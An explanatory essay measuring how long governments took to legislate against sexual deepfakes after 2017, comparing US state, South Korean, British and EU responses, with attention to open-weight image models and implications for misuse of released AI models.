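# How long regulators took to act on sexual deepfakes, and what the same delay would mean for dangerous uses of AI models

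## Sexual deepfakes, released models and the idea of regulatory lag

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or recording that shows a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. It is one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery, which also includes real intimate pictures shared without consent. Sexual deepfakes began to circulate in online communities in 2017. Broad criminal laws against them, duties on platforms to remove them and bans on the tools that make them came mostly between 2024 and 2026.

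The gap between those dates is an example of regulatory lag, the time between the start of a harm and an official response to it. The case is relevant beyond sexual abuse because people caused much of the harm with software that anyone could download, and developers now release far more general AI models in the same way. Someone who fears that a downloaded model will help a person make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network might reasonably see the deepfake years as a preview, though whether the comparison holds depends on what happened during those years.

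Writers use different terms for sexual deepfakes. The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Toparlak prefer "sexual digital forgeries" to "deepfake pornography" because it conveys both the fraud and the lack of consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, uses "AI nudification" for any use of generative AI to make explicit images of real people without their consent. "Nudification tool" is a narrower term for an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude.

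### From face swaps to a single photograph

The Regulatory Review's *Reckoning With the Rise of Deepfakes* dates the first known deepfakes to 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities laid over other bodies. The method relied on autoencoders, neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. *MesoNet* (2018), an early paper on detecting forged faces, describes an autoencoder that compresses an image from 12,288 values to 1,024.

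To swap faces, the software trains two autoencoders, one on pictures of person A and the other on person B. They share an encoder, but each has its own decoder. The encoder learns to represent both faces, while each decoder learns to draw only one. The user then runs a video frame of A through the encoder and rebuilds it with B's decoder. This produces B's face with A's expression and lighting, which the software merges back into the frame.

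Face swapping required hundreds or even thousands of photographs of both people, according to *Deepfake Detection using Biological Features* (2023), a survey of the field. In 2017, that many photographs existed of film stars but not of most private people. The technique still spread quickly. By the time of another survey, *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), programmers had published a number of free face-swapping tools that built on the Reddit user's original network. Nudification tools also existed by then. One of them, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind this kind of abuse.

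The large change came in 2022, with image generators that draw a realistic picture from a typed description. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model on its own servers. It filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and suspended suspicious users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. When they are open, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and its developer cannot recall it.

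Stability AI attached a licence and a filter for sexual images, but a licence is nearly unenforceable when strangers keep the file on their own machines, and users who downloaded the model could easily switch the filter off. Others then uploaded altered versions of the model. A personalisation technique that came out in September 2022 cut the number of pictures needed of a given person to between three and five. Developers of nudification tools added simple interfaces, and now a user with no technical skill can upload a yearbook photo or a social media post and have a fake nude within minutes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites a recent audit of 20 websites that sell this as a paid service.

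Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make such images of particular people, although other researchers did get it to produce some sexual content. The comparison suggests that open weights contributed to the later abuse, but it cannot show how much, because the two models also differed in their training data. It does show that once the file was released, no later rule addressed to Stability AI could control the copies.

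### Measuring the delay

Regulatory lag is a subtraction:

L = t(response) − t(start)

Here t(start) is the date the harm began and t(response) is the date of some official response. Someone has to choose both dates, so a lag means very little unless both are given.

Two further dates lie between the first abuse and a real fall in the harm. On one of them lawmakers begin to treat the problem seriously, and on the other a rule comes into force. They divide the lag into stages:

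L = A + W + E

The attention delay, A, runs from the first abuse until lawmakers take it seriously. The lawmaking delay, W, runs from then until a rule is in force, and the enforcement delay, E, runs from then until the rule has a measurable effect on the harm. The three add up to L only if L is measured up to that effect. If it is measured only until a rule takes force, it equals A + W.

If nobody can yet show that the harm has fallen, E has no end date and we can give only a minimum. Statisticians call such cases censored, and an average that leaves them out will be too short. Showing a fall also requires a baseline. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. That count is usable as a baseline for traffic but a poor one for victims, since a single visitor may make no images or hundreds.

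In an invented country, someone posts the first sexual deepfake of a local actress in March of year 1. Parliament holds its first serious hearing in September of year 4. A cheap app goes on sale in June of year 5, and fakes of private citizens start to appear. Parliament passes an act in March of year 6, the act takes effect in January of year 7, and by March of year 9 visits to nudification sites have halved. The attention delay is three years and six months, the lawmaking delay two years and four months, and the enforcement delay two years and two months, for a total of eight years. Measuring from a different event, such as the app's release, would give a different total.

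| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First fake | Visits halve | 8 years |
| First fake | Act in force | 5 years 10 months |
| First fake | Act passed | 5 years |
| First hearing | Act passed | 1 year 6 months |
| Cheap app | Act passed | 9 months |

Every row is correct, but a minister will quote the nine months and a campaigner the eight years. The last row is also a fair measure, because the app arguably began a different harm, one that reaches people who are not famous. If that is the harm we care about, we should measure the delay from year 5.

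The measured lag depends just as much on which response is counted. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* sorts the technologies involved by role: some create the images, others distribute them, search engines and app stores help people find the tools, developer platforms keep the tools running, and payment processors collect the money. Governments can act on each separately, and each action has its own lag. A single statute can also contain more than one response. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery, AI-generated or not, and requires platforms to remove a flagged image within 48 hours.

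### Does law trail technology?

The best-known account of why control comes late is the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when a technology is still easy to steer, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify steering it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

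The dilemma only partly fits sexual deepfakes. It describes an early phase in which a technology's consequences are unknown, but the first known use of this technology was itself the abuse. Lawmakers in 2017 could not easily have known how cheap the method would become or that it would reach schoolchildren, but they could already see what it was being used for. Ignorance of the consequences can therefore explain only part of a long attention delay.

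Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. There he recommends that society prefer technologies that are easy to correct, rather than try to predict better. With such technologies, options stay open, mistakes come to light quickly, and the "control cost" is low, his term for what it takes to apply a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. By that standard, releasing open weights has a very high control cost, because the developer can publish a safer model but cannot withdraw the old one.

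Writers on law and technology use a related idea, the pacing problem. In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant described a growing gap between emerging technologies and the law, as technology sped up while legislatures, regulators and courts did not. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article sceptical of new technology statutes, describes the resulting choice as one between "reckless action", meaning rules made without enough facts, and "paralysis".

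Lyria Bennett Moses disputes the idea that law lags behind technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that people who lament law's failure to "keep up" rarely define keeping up, and that most inventions leave nothing to catch up with, since all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. Courts also supply a default response, because a judge cannot refuse to decide a case on the ground that parliament has not legislated. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, adds that the metaphor of a race wrongly treats law and technology as two objects at measurable stages of progress.

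She accepts that law sometimes needs to change. Her 2007 article lists four problems that new technology can cause: a new practice may call for a special law, it may be unclear how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason behind a rule may have disappeared. Sexual deepfakes raise at least the first three. As of 2025 all 50 American states had laws on non-consensual intimate imagery, but only some had updated the wording to include deepfakes, according to The Regulatory Review. A statute about private pictures may well not cover an image that puts the victim's face on an invented body. Her 2003 article identifies another problem that seems to me at least as important here. Technology can make a rule much harder to enforce without changing it, as digital copying did with copyright. A deepfake victim with a valid legal claim faces the same difficulty when the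 person responsible is an anonymous user of a foreign website.

Scholars disagree about how far existing law covers deepfakes. Michael Murray argues that lawmakers can work with privacy law, trademark law and the right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their likeness. Andrew Street also favours the right of publicity, but he thinks trademark and copyright fall short because they target commercial use and do not give people ownership of their identity. *Law Proofing the Future* goes furthest, arguing that the general tools of the common law are already the most powerful available, that special statutes tend to protect incumbents and age badly, and that legislators who feel they must "do something" often ban conduct that is already illegal. Online deepfakes are among its examples.

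The objection is a good reply to anyone who says there was no law before the deepfake statutes, but it is a weaker reason to reject the measurement of delay. A victim can claim damages only after the event and only from a defendant they can find, and the claim does not close the site that made the image or oblige a platform to remove it within two days. The time governments took to adopt those measures is therefore still worth measuring, even if victims could already sue under the common law. But where old law applied and nobody used it, part of the delay was due to slow enforcement rather than slow lawmaking.

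*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of delay. The paper is about how robots that run on general AI models affect workers, but the distinctions are useful here too. Observational lag lasts until officials can reliably see what is happening. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag runs from measurable losses to the arrival of support for the people who bear them. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

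That last rule is useful here, since politicians condemned deepfakes long before they legislated. Liu's stages do not correspond exactly to attention, lawmaking and enforcement. The institutional clock starts later than the first abuse and can stop when a review opens, well before any rule is binding, so it will usually give a shorter figure than A + W. The distributive lag captures something that a fall in total harm would miss, because a victim can get her own pictures removed while the number of pictures keeps rising. Liu also asks for figures on coverage as well as time, because an agency can respond quickly to the cases it sees but see very few. Response times alone could easily mislead in this way for deepfakes, since some victims never learn that the images exist.

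Liu proposes measures of lag but reports no measured lags, and the article's numerical triggers are illustrations. The lags often come in sequence, but Liu warns that they need not. The same caution applies to A, W and E, which describe one response in one jurisdiction. A country may pass a narrow law early, neglect the problem for years and then start again.

Why was the regulatory lag long for sexual deepfakes? Lawmakers may have failed to notice the abuse, noticed it but struggled to write a rule, or written rules that barely touched the tools. A second question is whether the delay for this one harm can be used to predict anything about another, such as a biological or cyber attack that someone carries out with the help of a downloaded model.

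## How long the delay was

A common estimate of the delay is seven years, roughly the time between December 2017, when the press first reported on sexual deepfakes, and May 2025, when the United States made publishing them a federal crime. The exact figure is seven years and five months, or 89 months. The estimate is reasonable, but it covers one country and one kind of response. Virginia had a law in force 19 months after the first press report, and the European Union's ban on nudification systems will apply 108 months after it.

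### Where to start the clock

On 2 November 2017 someone opened a Reddit forum for face-swapped pornographic videos, according to Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford. The first detailed press report, Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (2017), appeared on 11 December in Motherboard, VICE's technology site, and described a fake video of the actress Gal Gadot. By mid-January 2018 forum members had built FakeApp, an easy-to-use program for making such videos, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*.

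December 2017 is a better starting point than November for judging officials, because few people outside the forum could have known about the videos until the article appeared. Starting in November would add one month to every lag. Counting from the AI videos also seems better than counting from years earlier, when people were already faking nude photographs with ordinary editing software. In Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*, the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet says that the older methods were quite limited, and that a large enough change in scale and realism can make something a different kind of problem.

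A second possible start is June 2019. On 26 June, *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* (Cole, 2019) reported on DeepNude, a nudification tool that cost $50. Because it worked from one photograph, it extended the threat to women who were not famous. Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019) dates the app's launch to March, so June is when the public learned of it. Its creator withdrew it the day after Cole's article, and the developers wrote that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high" (BBC, *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*). No government has acted as quickly, though other nudification tools replaced the app.

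The third is 22 August 2022, when Stability AI openly released Stable Diffusion, according to the think tank Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Most newer home computers could run the model, which needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory according to the company's notice, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

There is some evidence that the volume of abuse rose soon afterwards. *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, cites researchers who found 113,000 uploads to 35 websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54 per cent more than in the whole of 2022. That is about 12,600 a month, roughly double the 2022 rate of 6,100. The figures leave out anything sent by private message. They also do not separate face swaps from the output of image generators,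 so they do not show how much of the increase came from Stable Diffusion.

### Where to stop it

Virginia was the first American state to legislate against sexual deepfakes. A member of its House of Delegates introduced a bill on 14 January 2019, the governor signed it on 18 March and it took effect on 1 July, according to Plural Policy's legislative record, *HB 2678* (2019). In 2014 the state had banned the malicious spreading of real intimate pictures, in what is now the Code of Virginia section *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another*. The 2019 bill widened that offence to cover images altered to depict a recognisable person.

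South Korea was next. On 17 March 2020, its Cabinet approved an amendment to the law on sexual violence, and the change took effect on 25 June. People who made or distributed sexual deepfakes faced up to five years in prison, Oh reported in *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment*, citing a Ministry of Justice announcement.

The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and the President signed it on 19 May. Its ban on publishing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes took effect at once (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Online platforms had another year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a process for victims to request removal (U.S. Congress, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025; Federal Trade Commission, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

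In the United Kingdom, the offence of creating a sexual deepfake came into force on 6 February 2026. The EU ban on nudification systems applies from 2 December 2026, so any figure for its delay assumes the ban starts on schedule.

The table gives the lag in months for each pairing. Each lag is the difference between calendar months, so it can be off by up to a month. A minus sign means the rule came before the event.

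| Response | Date | From first press report (December 2017) | From DeepNude (June 2019) | From Stable Diffusion (August 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's law in force | 1 July 2019 | 19 | 1 | −37 |
| South Korea's amendment in force | 25 June 2020 | 30 | 12 | −26 |
| US Take It Down Act signed | 19 May 2025 | 89 | 71 | 33 |
| UK creation offence in force | 6 February 2026 | 98 | 80 | 42 |
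| US platform duties begin | 19 May 2026 | 101 | 83 | 45 |
| EU ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 108 | 90 | 52 |

The delay is 56 months shorter if counted from August 2022 instead of December 2017, and 89 months longer if counted to the EU ban instead of Virginia's law.

Of Virginia's 19 months, about 13 passed between Cole's article and the introduction of the bill, and about five and a half between the introduction and the law taking effect. If we treat the introduction as the point when lawmakers took the matter seriously, even this short lag was mostly attention delay.

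The time between an event and a law doesn't show that the government was responding to that event. Virginia's law took effect five days after the DeepNude story, but the governor had signed it more than three months before the story, in the month the app went on sale. The negative delays in the Stable Diffusion column are clearer cases. Virginia's and South Korea's laws against face-swap videos were already in place when Stable Diffusion, a much easier method, was released.

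South Korea extended its early law in October 2024, when the Cabinet approved penalties for merely possessing sexual deepfakes, according to Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*. That was 82 months after the first press report and more than four years after the original amendment took effect. South Korea's lag is therefore 30 months if measured to the original amendment, or 82 if measured to the approval of possession penalties. A comparison with another country should use the figure that matches that country's law.

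The six responses also differ in whom or what they regulate. Virginia's law and the US federal criminal ban punish people who spread an image, the British offence punishes people who make one, and South Korea had covered both groups by 2020. The US removal duty applies to platforms, and the EU ban applies to the tools themselves. The rules for platforms and tools came last. This order matters for any comparison with open-weight models, because punishing a person who misuses a model is different from regulating the model.

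The United States has no federal rule yet on the tools used to make sexual deepfakes, so that delay has not ended. Tushnet said in early 2026, more than eight years after the first press report, that no American law even required toolmakers to install guardrails. Her statement may be slightly too strong for the states. The *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts nine state laws from the first half of 2025 that regulate technology companies in connection with deepfakes. That category covers both companies that supply the software and platforms that host the results, so the number that bind toolmakers may be small.

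For images of children, the lag may even be negative, because American law covered realistic fakes some 14 years before the Reddit forum opened. In 1996 Congress extended the definition of child pornography to computer-generated pictures that appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down parts of that law as overbroad in 2002. The next year Congress passed a narrower version, for computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from a real minor, as Ballotpedia recounts. The long lags in the table are mainly for images of adults.

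### How the American states caught up

The United States gives a better measure of how many people had protection than a single early law does, because 50 state legislatures faced the same technology at the same time and each could act alone.

Only Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. Hawaii and Georgia followed in 2021, and Illinois, Texas, New York, Minnesota and Louisiana in 2023. Those nine states were fewer than a fifth of the total but held about 40 per cent of the American population at the 2020 census. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 state bills, also lists Texas for 2019, but it includes deepfakes on any subject, and MultiState dates the Texan laws on sexual deepfakes to 2023.

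Ballotpedia counted 32 states in January 2025 and 45 on 10 July. The latest figure, from its *Deepfake policy in the United States*, is 46 states on 9 January 2026.

A useful way to read such a series is through the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For state laws we can estimate it over any period as

h = n / r

where n is the number of states that pass their first law in the period and r is the number that had none when it began. To get a rate per year, we then adjust for the length of the period.

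| Period | States without a law at the start | States that passed a first law | Running total | Share of remaining states that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 4% over three years |
| 2023 | 46 | 5 | 9 | 11% |
| 2024 | 41 | 23 | 32 | 56% |
| January to 10 July 2025 | 18 | 13 | 45 | 72% in about six months |
| 11 July 2025 to 9 January 2026 | 5 | 1 | 46 | 20% in six months |

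Between 2020 and 2022, a state without a law on sexual deepfakes had little more than a 1 per cent chance of passing one in a given year. In 2024 the chance was more than 50 per cent. The twenty-fifth state must have acted in 2024, so the typical state took between six and seven years to act after the first press report. The common estimate of seven years is therefore reasonably accurate for the states, even though it is based on the date of a federal act.

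The series uses MultiState's tracker up to 2023 and Ballotpedia's from 2025, and the two do not match exactly. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that 22 states passed 29 laws in 2024. Even if all 22 were acting for the first time, adding them to the earlier nine gives 31 states, one short of Ballotpedia's 32. Some of the 22 may well have amended earlier laws, so the 56 per cent for 2024 is probably too high. MultiState alone still shows a large jump, since it names seven laws from 2023 and counts 29 from 2024.

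The trackers also differ over what counts as a law. Ballotpedia includes statutes that protect only children. In July 2025 it reported that 33 of its 45 states had legislated for both adults and minors, but in January 2026 it reported 18 of 46. States seldom repeal such laws, so it is much more likely that Ballotpedia changed its classification or made an error in one of the figures. The advocacy group Public Citizen applied a stricter test in *Two-Thirds of States Enact Bills Protecting Public from Deepfake Porn*. When Oklahoma passed its law, two-thirds of states protected the general public and four more protected only minors. An adult victim was therefore less likely to live in a state with a specific law protecting adults than the figure of 45 or 46 suggests.

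All these counts may understate protection in another way. MultiState notes an argument that many states' existing laws on non-consensual pornography were already broad enough to cover deepfakes, and that lawmakers amended them only to be certain. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen says people often assume they have such protection but generally do not. The answer depends on the wording of each state's law, so it can't be found by counting states.

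### The jump after 2022

The increase covers more than sexual deepfakes. Ballotpedia found that states had enacted 174 deepfake laws of all kinds between 2019 and 10 July 2025, and that 82 per cent of them dated from 2024 or 2025. That is about 143 laws in a year and a half, or nearly eight a month, compared with about 31 in the previous five years, or roughly one every two months. Sexual deepfakes were the most common subject of the recent laws, accounting for 42 of the 64 enacted in the first half of 2025.

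Most of this legislation came after the tools became much easier to use in 2022, which is consistent with easier tools having caused it. Among states that had not yet acted, the share that did so started to climb in 2023, the first full year after Stable Diffusion's release. By then fakes of female high school students were circulating in their schools, and MultiState reports that parents, school officials and lawmakers were calling for legislation. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a report based on a tracker of state AI bills, links the rise directly to accessible generative tools. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, it counts one deepfake bill in 2022 and 59 in 2023.

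CAID's numbers are too rough to rely on heavily, though. It counts only 42 bills introduced in 2024, whereas Ballotpedia's figures imply that states enacted about 79 that year. CAID omits some states from its yearly series and finds bills by keyword, which probably explains part of the gap. A rise is believable, but CAID's increase from one bill to 59 probably exaggerates it.

Other causes also contributed to the wave of laws. Laws on political deepfakes spread in the same period, from 21 states to 28 in the first half of 2025. Fakes becoming easier to make might account for those laws too, but so might the 2024 presidential election. ChatGPT had also made legislatures more interested in AI. States copy one another's laws, so adoption tends to start slowly and then speed up even when the underlying problem hasn't changed. The 2022 tools came before the wave of laws, but the dates don't show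 how large the wave would have been without the tools.

### The earlier laws on real intimate images

American states also took years to ban the sharing of real sexual pictures without consent, often by a former partner. South Carolina became the fiftieth state to do so in 2025, according to Harvard Gazette. Virginia's law dates from 2014, so full coverage took at least 11 years. By contrast, 46 states had legislated on sexual deepfakes within six and a half years of Virginia's 2019 law.

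The comparison exaggerates how much faster states acted on deepfakes, because it counts only 46 states for deepfakes but all 50 for real images. The last few states to pass such laws tend to be slow, and the forty-sixth must have banned the sharing of real images before 2025.

The later laws also built on the earlier ones. MultiState observed that by late 2023 most states had a statute on non-consensual pornography that they could amend to mention deepfakes. Virginia amended its statute within six months of the bill's introduction. A legislature without such a statute would have had to define the offence, the required intent and the exceptions from scratch. The deepfake delays therefore show how long legislatures take when a close legal precedent already exists, and legislating against a harm without one could easily take longer.

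States were still passing both kinds of law in the same years. In 2025, South Carolina became the last state to outlaw sharing real intimate images without consent, and at least 13 other states added laws against sexual deepfakes. Some legislatures were dealing with both problems at once.

### Which lag answers which question

Since the measured lag can be anything from 19 months to 108, each question about the delay needs its own interval.

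| Question | Interval that answers it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Why did lawmakers notice so late? | First press report to the rise in state bills in 2023 | 5 to 6 years |
| Why did writing the law take so long? | The 2023 rise to the national and EU rules | About 1½ to 4 years |
| Did the rules affect the tools? | Start of each rule to a measurable fall in use | No end date yet |
| Were governments faster after biological and cyber incidents? | First public report to first binding national rule | 30 months in South Korea, 89 in the United States |
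| What would the same delay cost if released models aided attacks? | Open release to a federal crime, with the full American lag as a longer case | 33 months, or 89 |
| Can rules come before the harm? | The negative lags | 26 to 37 months early, and about 14 years for images of children |
| What can the delay forecast? | The whole range | 19 to 108 months |

The least certain part is how the delay divides between getting Congress's attention and passing a law. If serious treatment began in 2023, getting attention took 61 to 72 of the 89 months before the Take It Down Act, and lawmaking took the other 17 to 28. But Ballotpedia notes that senators considered bills that mentioned deepfakes as early as 2018. If those bills count as serious treatment, Congress noticed within about a year and then took more than six years to pass a law. Whether they count depends on how much effort went into them.

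The 33-month figure is the closest match for estimating the consequences of a delay in acting on dangerous models, because it is counted from August 2022, when a developer released a capable model that it could not recall. It is also the more favourable figure for governments, since by then the abuse had been public for more than four years and Virginia and South Korea had already written laws that others could copy. A government facing a new kind of attack might have neither advantage, so the consequences of an 89-month delay are worth estimating too.

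## Why lawmakers took years to notice

If Congress began to treat sexual deepfakes seriously in 2023, it took five to six years to start. Ignorance does not explain this delay well, because the basic facts were public early on. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online that summer and found that 96 per cent were pornographic. Legislators may have thought the abuse too rare to need a law, or been watching for fake election videos instead. They may also have cared less because nearly all the victims were women.

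### Few makers, many viewers

Ajder and colleagues worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. They found dedicated deepfake sites through search engines and forums, scraped the largest ones and ran keyword searches on ten mainstream pornography sites. Nine dedicated sites held 13,254 of the videos they found. Deeptrace had found 7,964 videos seven months earlier.

Making the videos still took specialist skill. One service asked customers for 250 photographs of the target and took two days. The free code was too hard for most people to use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Kamachee and colleagues write that the methods available before 2022 required skill or time, or gave results that looked fake. Thirteen forums for people who made the videos reported about 96,000 members in total, a figure that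 counts people more than once if they joined more than one forum.

Far more people watched these videos than made them. Videos on the four biggest dedicated sites had drawn more than 134 million views, although the oldest such site had opened only in February 2018. An official who counted only the makers would have underestimated how many people the videos reached.

The 2019 count may also have made the victims look more unusual than they were. Deeptrace largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking internet, and it counted only videos, which left out the still pictures that DeepNude produced. It reported that 99 per cent of the women in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. The researchers got that figure by looking up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database of notable people. A student or an office worker would have no entry there, so the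 method was very unlikely to identify her.

The rarity of sexual deepfakes is a plausible reason for the slow start, but some lawmakers acted early. Virginia's bill dates from January 2019, when the known total was about 8,000 videos. South Koreans made up 25 per cent of the women in the pornographic videos and Americans 41 per cent, so the average South Korean was nearly four times as likely to appear in one as the average American. South Korea had a national law in force almost five years before the United States did. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison is consistent with lawmakers acting sooner where the abuse was more concentrated.

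### What the counts show after 2022

The number of new deepfake videos rose steeply after 2022. The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* cites an Associated Press figure of more than 143,000 new videos in 2023 and compares it with Deeptrace's total of nearly 15,000. The first figure counts a year's uploads and the second counts everything online at one date, so it is fairer to compare monthly growth. Deeptrace's total grew by about 960 videos a month, against roughly 11,900 new videos a month in 2023. That is a twelvefold increase, though the two counts covered different sites and deletions would have lowered the earlier figure.

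*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023) is the main source on the tools. It gives Graphika's figure of 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023, an estimate supplied by the web-traffic firm Similarweb. There is no matching estimate for 2022, so the figure does not show a trend. To measure growth, Lakatos counted Reddit and X posts that linked to the providers and found 1,280 in all of 2022 and more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023. But the providers gave users free credits for bringing in customers, and many of the accounts looked automated, so the count measures advertising better than use. Lakatos attributes the growth mainly to open-source image models, which let more providers make realistic fakes cheaply. This is an informed judgement about the market that the data do not test.

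Later figures suggest that traffic has levelled off but not fallen. Indicator (2025), a publication that tracks online deception, recorded more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, up 4 per cent in six months. This figure is not directly comparable with Graphika's, which counted unique visitors to 34 sites.

The figures for children need the most care to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the American hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Companies file most hotline reports, and the form has a single box for generative AI. A company might tick it for a fake image, a typed request that produced nothing, or an old photograph found in training data.

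Amazon marked reports as AI-related when it found child sexual abuse material in training data. In the first half of 2025, the company filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-linked reports received by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). It later told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. In January 2026, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that for six months the public had mistaken these reports for a surge in AI-made images, and that the press release for a Senate bill had repeated the claim. Over the whole of 2025, Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse imagery.

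The rise from 4,700 to 67,000 may have a similar weakness. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* gives only 6,835 reports for the first half of 2024, so about nine in ten arrived in the second half. A few companies changing how they report could easily cause such a jump. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year, according to Pfefferkorn. If all of them carried the AI mark, they would make up nearly half of the 67,000, but it is unclear how many did.

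The hotline misses cases too. Between 2023 and 2025 its staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. The hotline also covers only children, whom American law already protected from realistic fakes.

NCMEC, the main national hotline, began to record AI-linked reports separately only in January 2023, about five years after the first press report. Until then, it had no figure to give Congress. Liu calls this observational lag, and it may partly explain when lawmakers took notice. Even in early 2024, the hotline's staff called the problem "nascent", according to Reuters' *US receives thousands of reports of AI-generated child abuse content* (2024).

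A British series that started earlier provides a useful check. The online-safety charity SWGfL handled 1,685 cases of non-consensual intimate imagery in 2019, 9,058 in 2022 and 18,413 in 2023. These include real pictures as well as deepfakes. The caseload had grown more than fivefold by the end of 2022, when Stable Diffusion had been public for about four months, so reports can multiply without image generators.

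None of these counts is good enough to give a growth rate for sexual deepfakes, but together they leave little doubt that the abuse became much more common after 2022, when lawmakers also became interested. The abuse's earlier rarity can therefore explain why their attention rose when it did, though it explains less well why thousands of videos and 134 million views had not drawn their attention sooner.

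### Watching for election fakes

In news coverage of the 2019 count, the sexual content easily became a secondary concern. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) opened with political crises before mentioning that 96 per cent of the videos were pornographic. Ajder complained at the time that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" (Tech Times, 2019). Deeptrace's own report has three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity.

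The evidence that deepfakes had harmed politics was thin. Deeptrace highlighted two cases. In Gabon, soldiers attempted a coup after a strange-looking video of the president led people to suspect a deepfake, and in Malaysia, a minister's supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video, so the political harm came from the suspicion of deepfakes.

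Congress followed the same priorities. Its panels met to consider whether faked scandals would undermine democracy, according to IEEE Spectrum. It is unclear which harm senators had in mind in their 2018 bills. One federal proposal described by Thomson Reuters, the Deepfake Report Act of 2019, would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report regularly on forgery technology. Congress passed a law to support research on the output of generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator. Neither measure offered victims of sexual deepfakes a remedy.

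This explanation is harder to apply to the states. In 2019 Virginia passed a law on sexual deepfakes, and California passed laws on both sexual and political ones. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found that most of the 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 concerned political or sexually explicit content, but the summary of their study does not count the two separately. Counts of enacted laws are more informative. According to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), 16 states passed election rules in the run-up to the 2024 vote, for a total of 20. About four states therefore had earlier election rules, while nine had laws on sexual deepfakes by the end of 2023. In spring 2025, 23 states had laws on election deepfakes and 33 had laws on intimate ones, according to Pluribus News.

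In the states, laws against election deepfakes mostly came after laws against sexual deepfakes, which is evidence against the idea that worry about elections pushed sexual deepfakes off the agenda. That explanation fits Congress better, because the early proposals there were general or political, but Congress did not pass a law against election deepfakes either. Much of its delay was probably ordinary slowness, which affected every kind of deepfake law.

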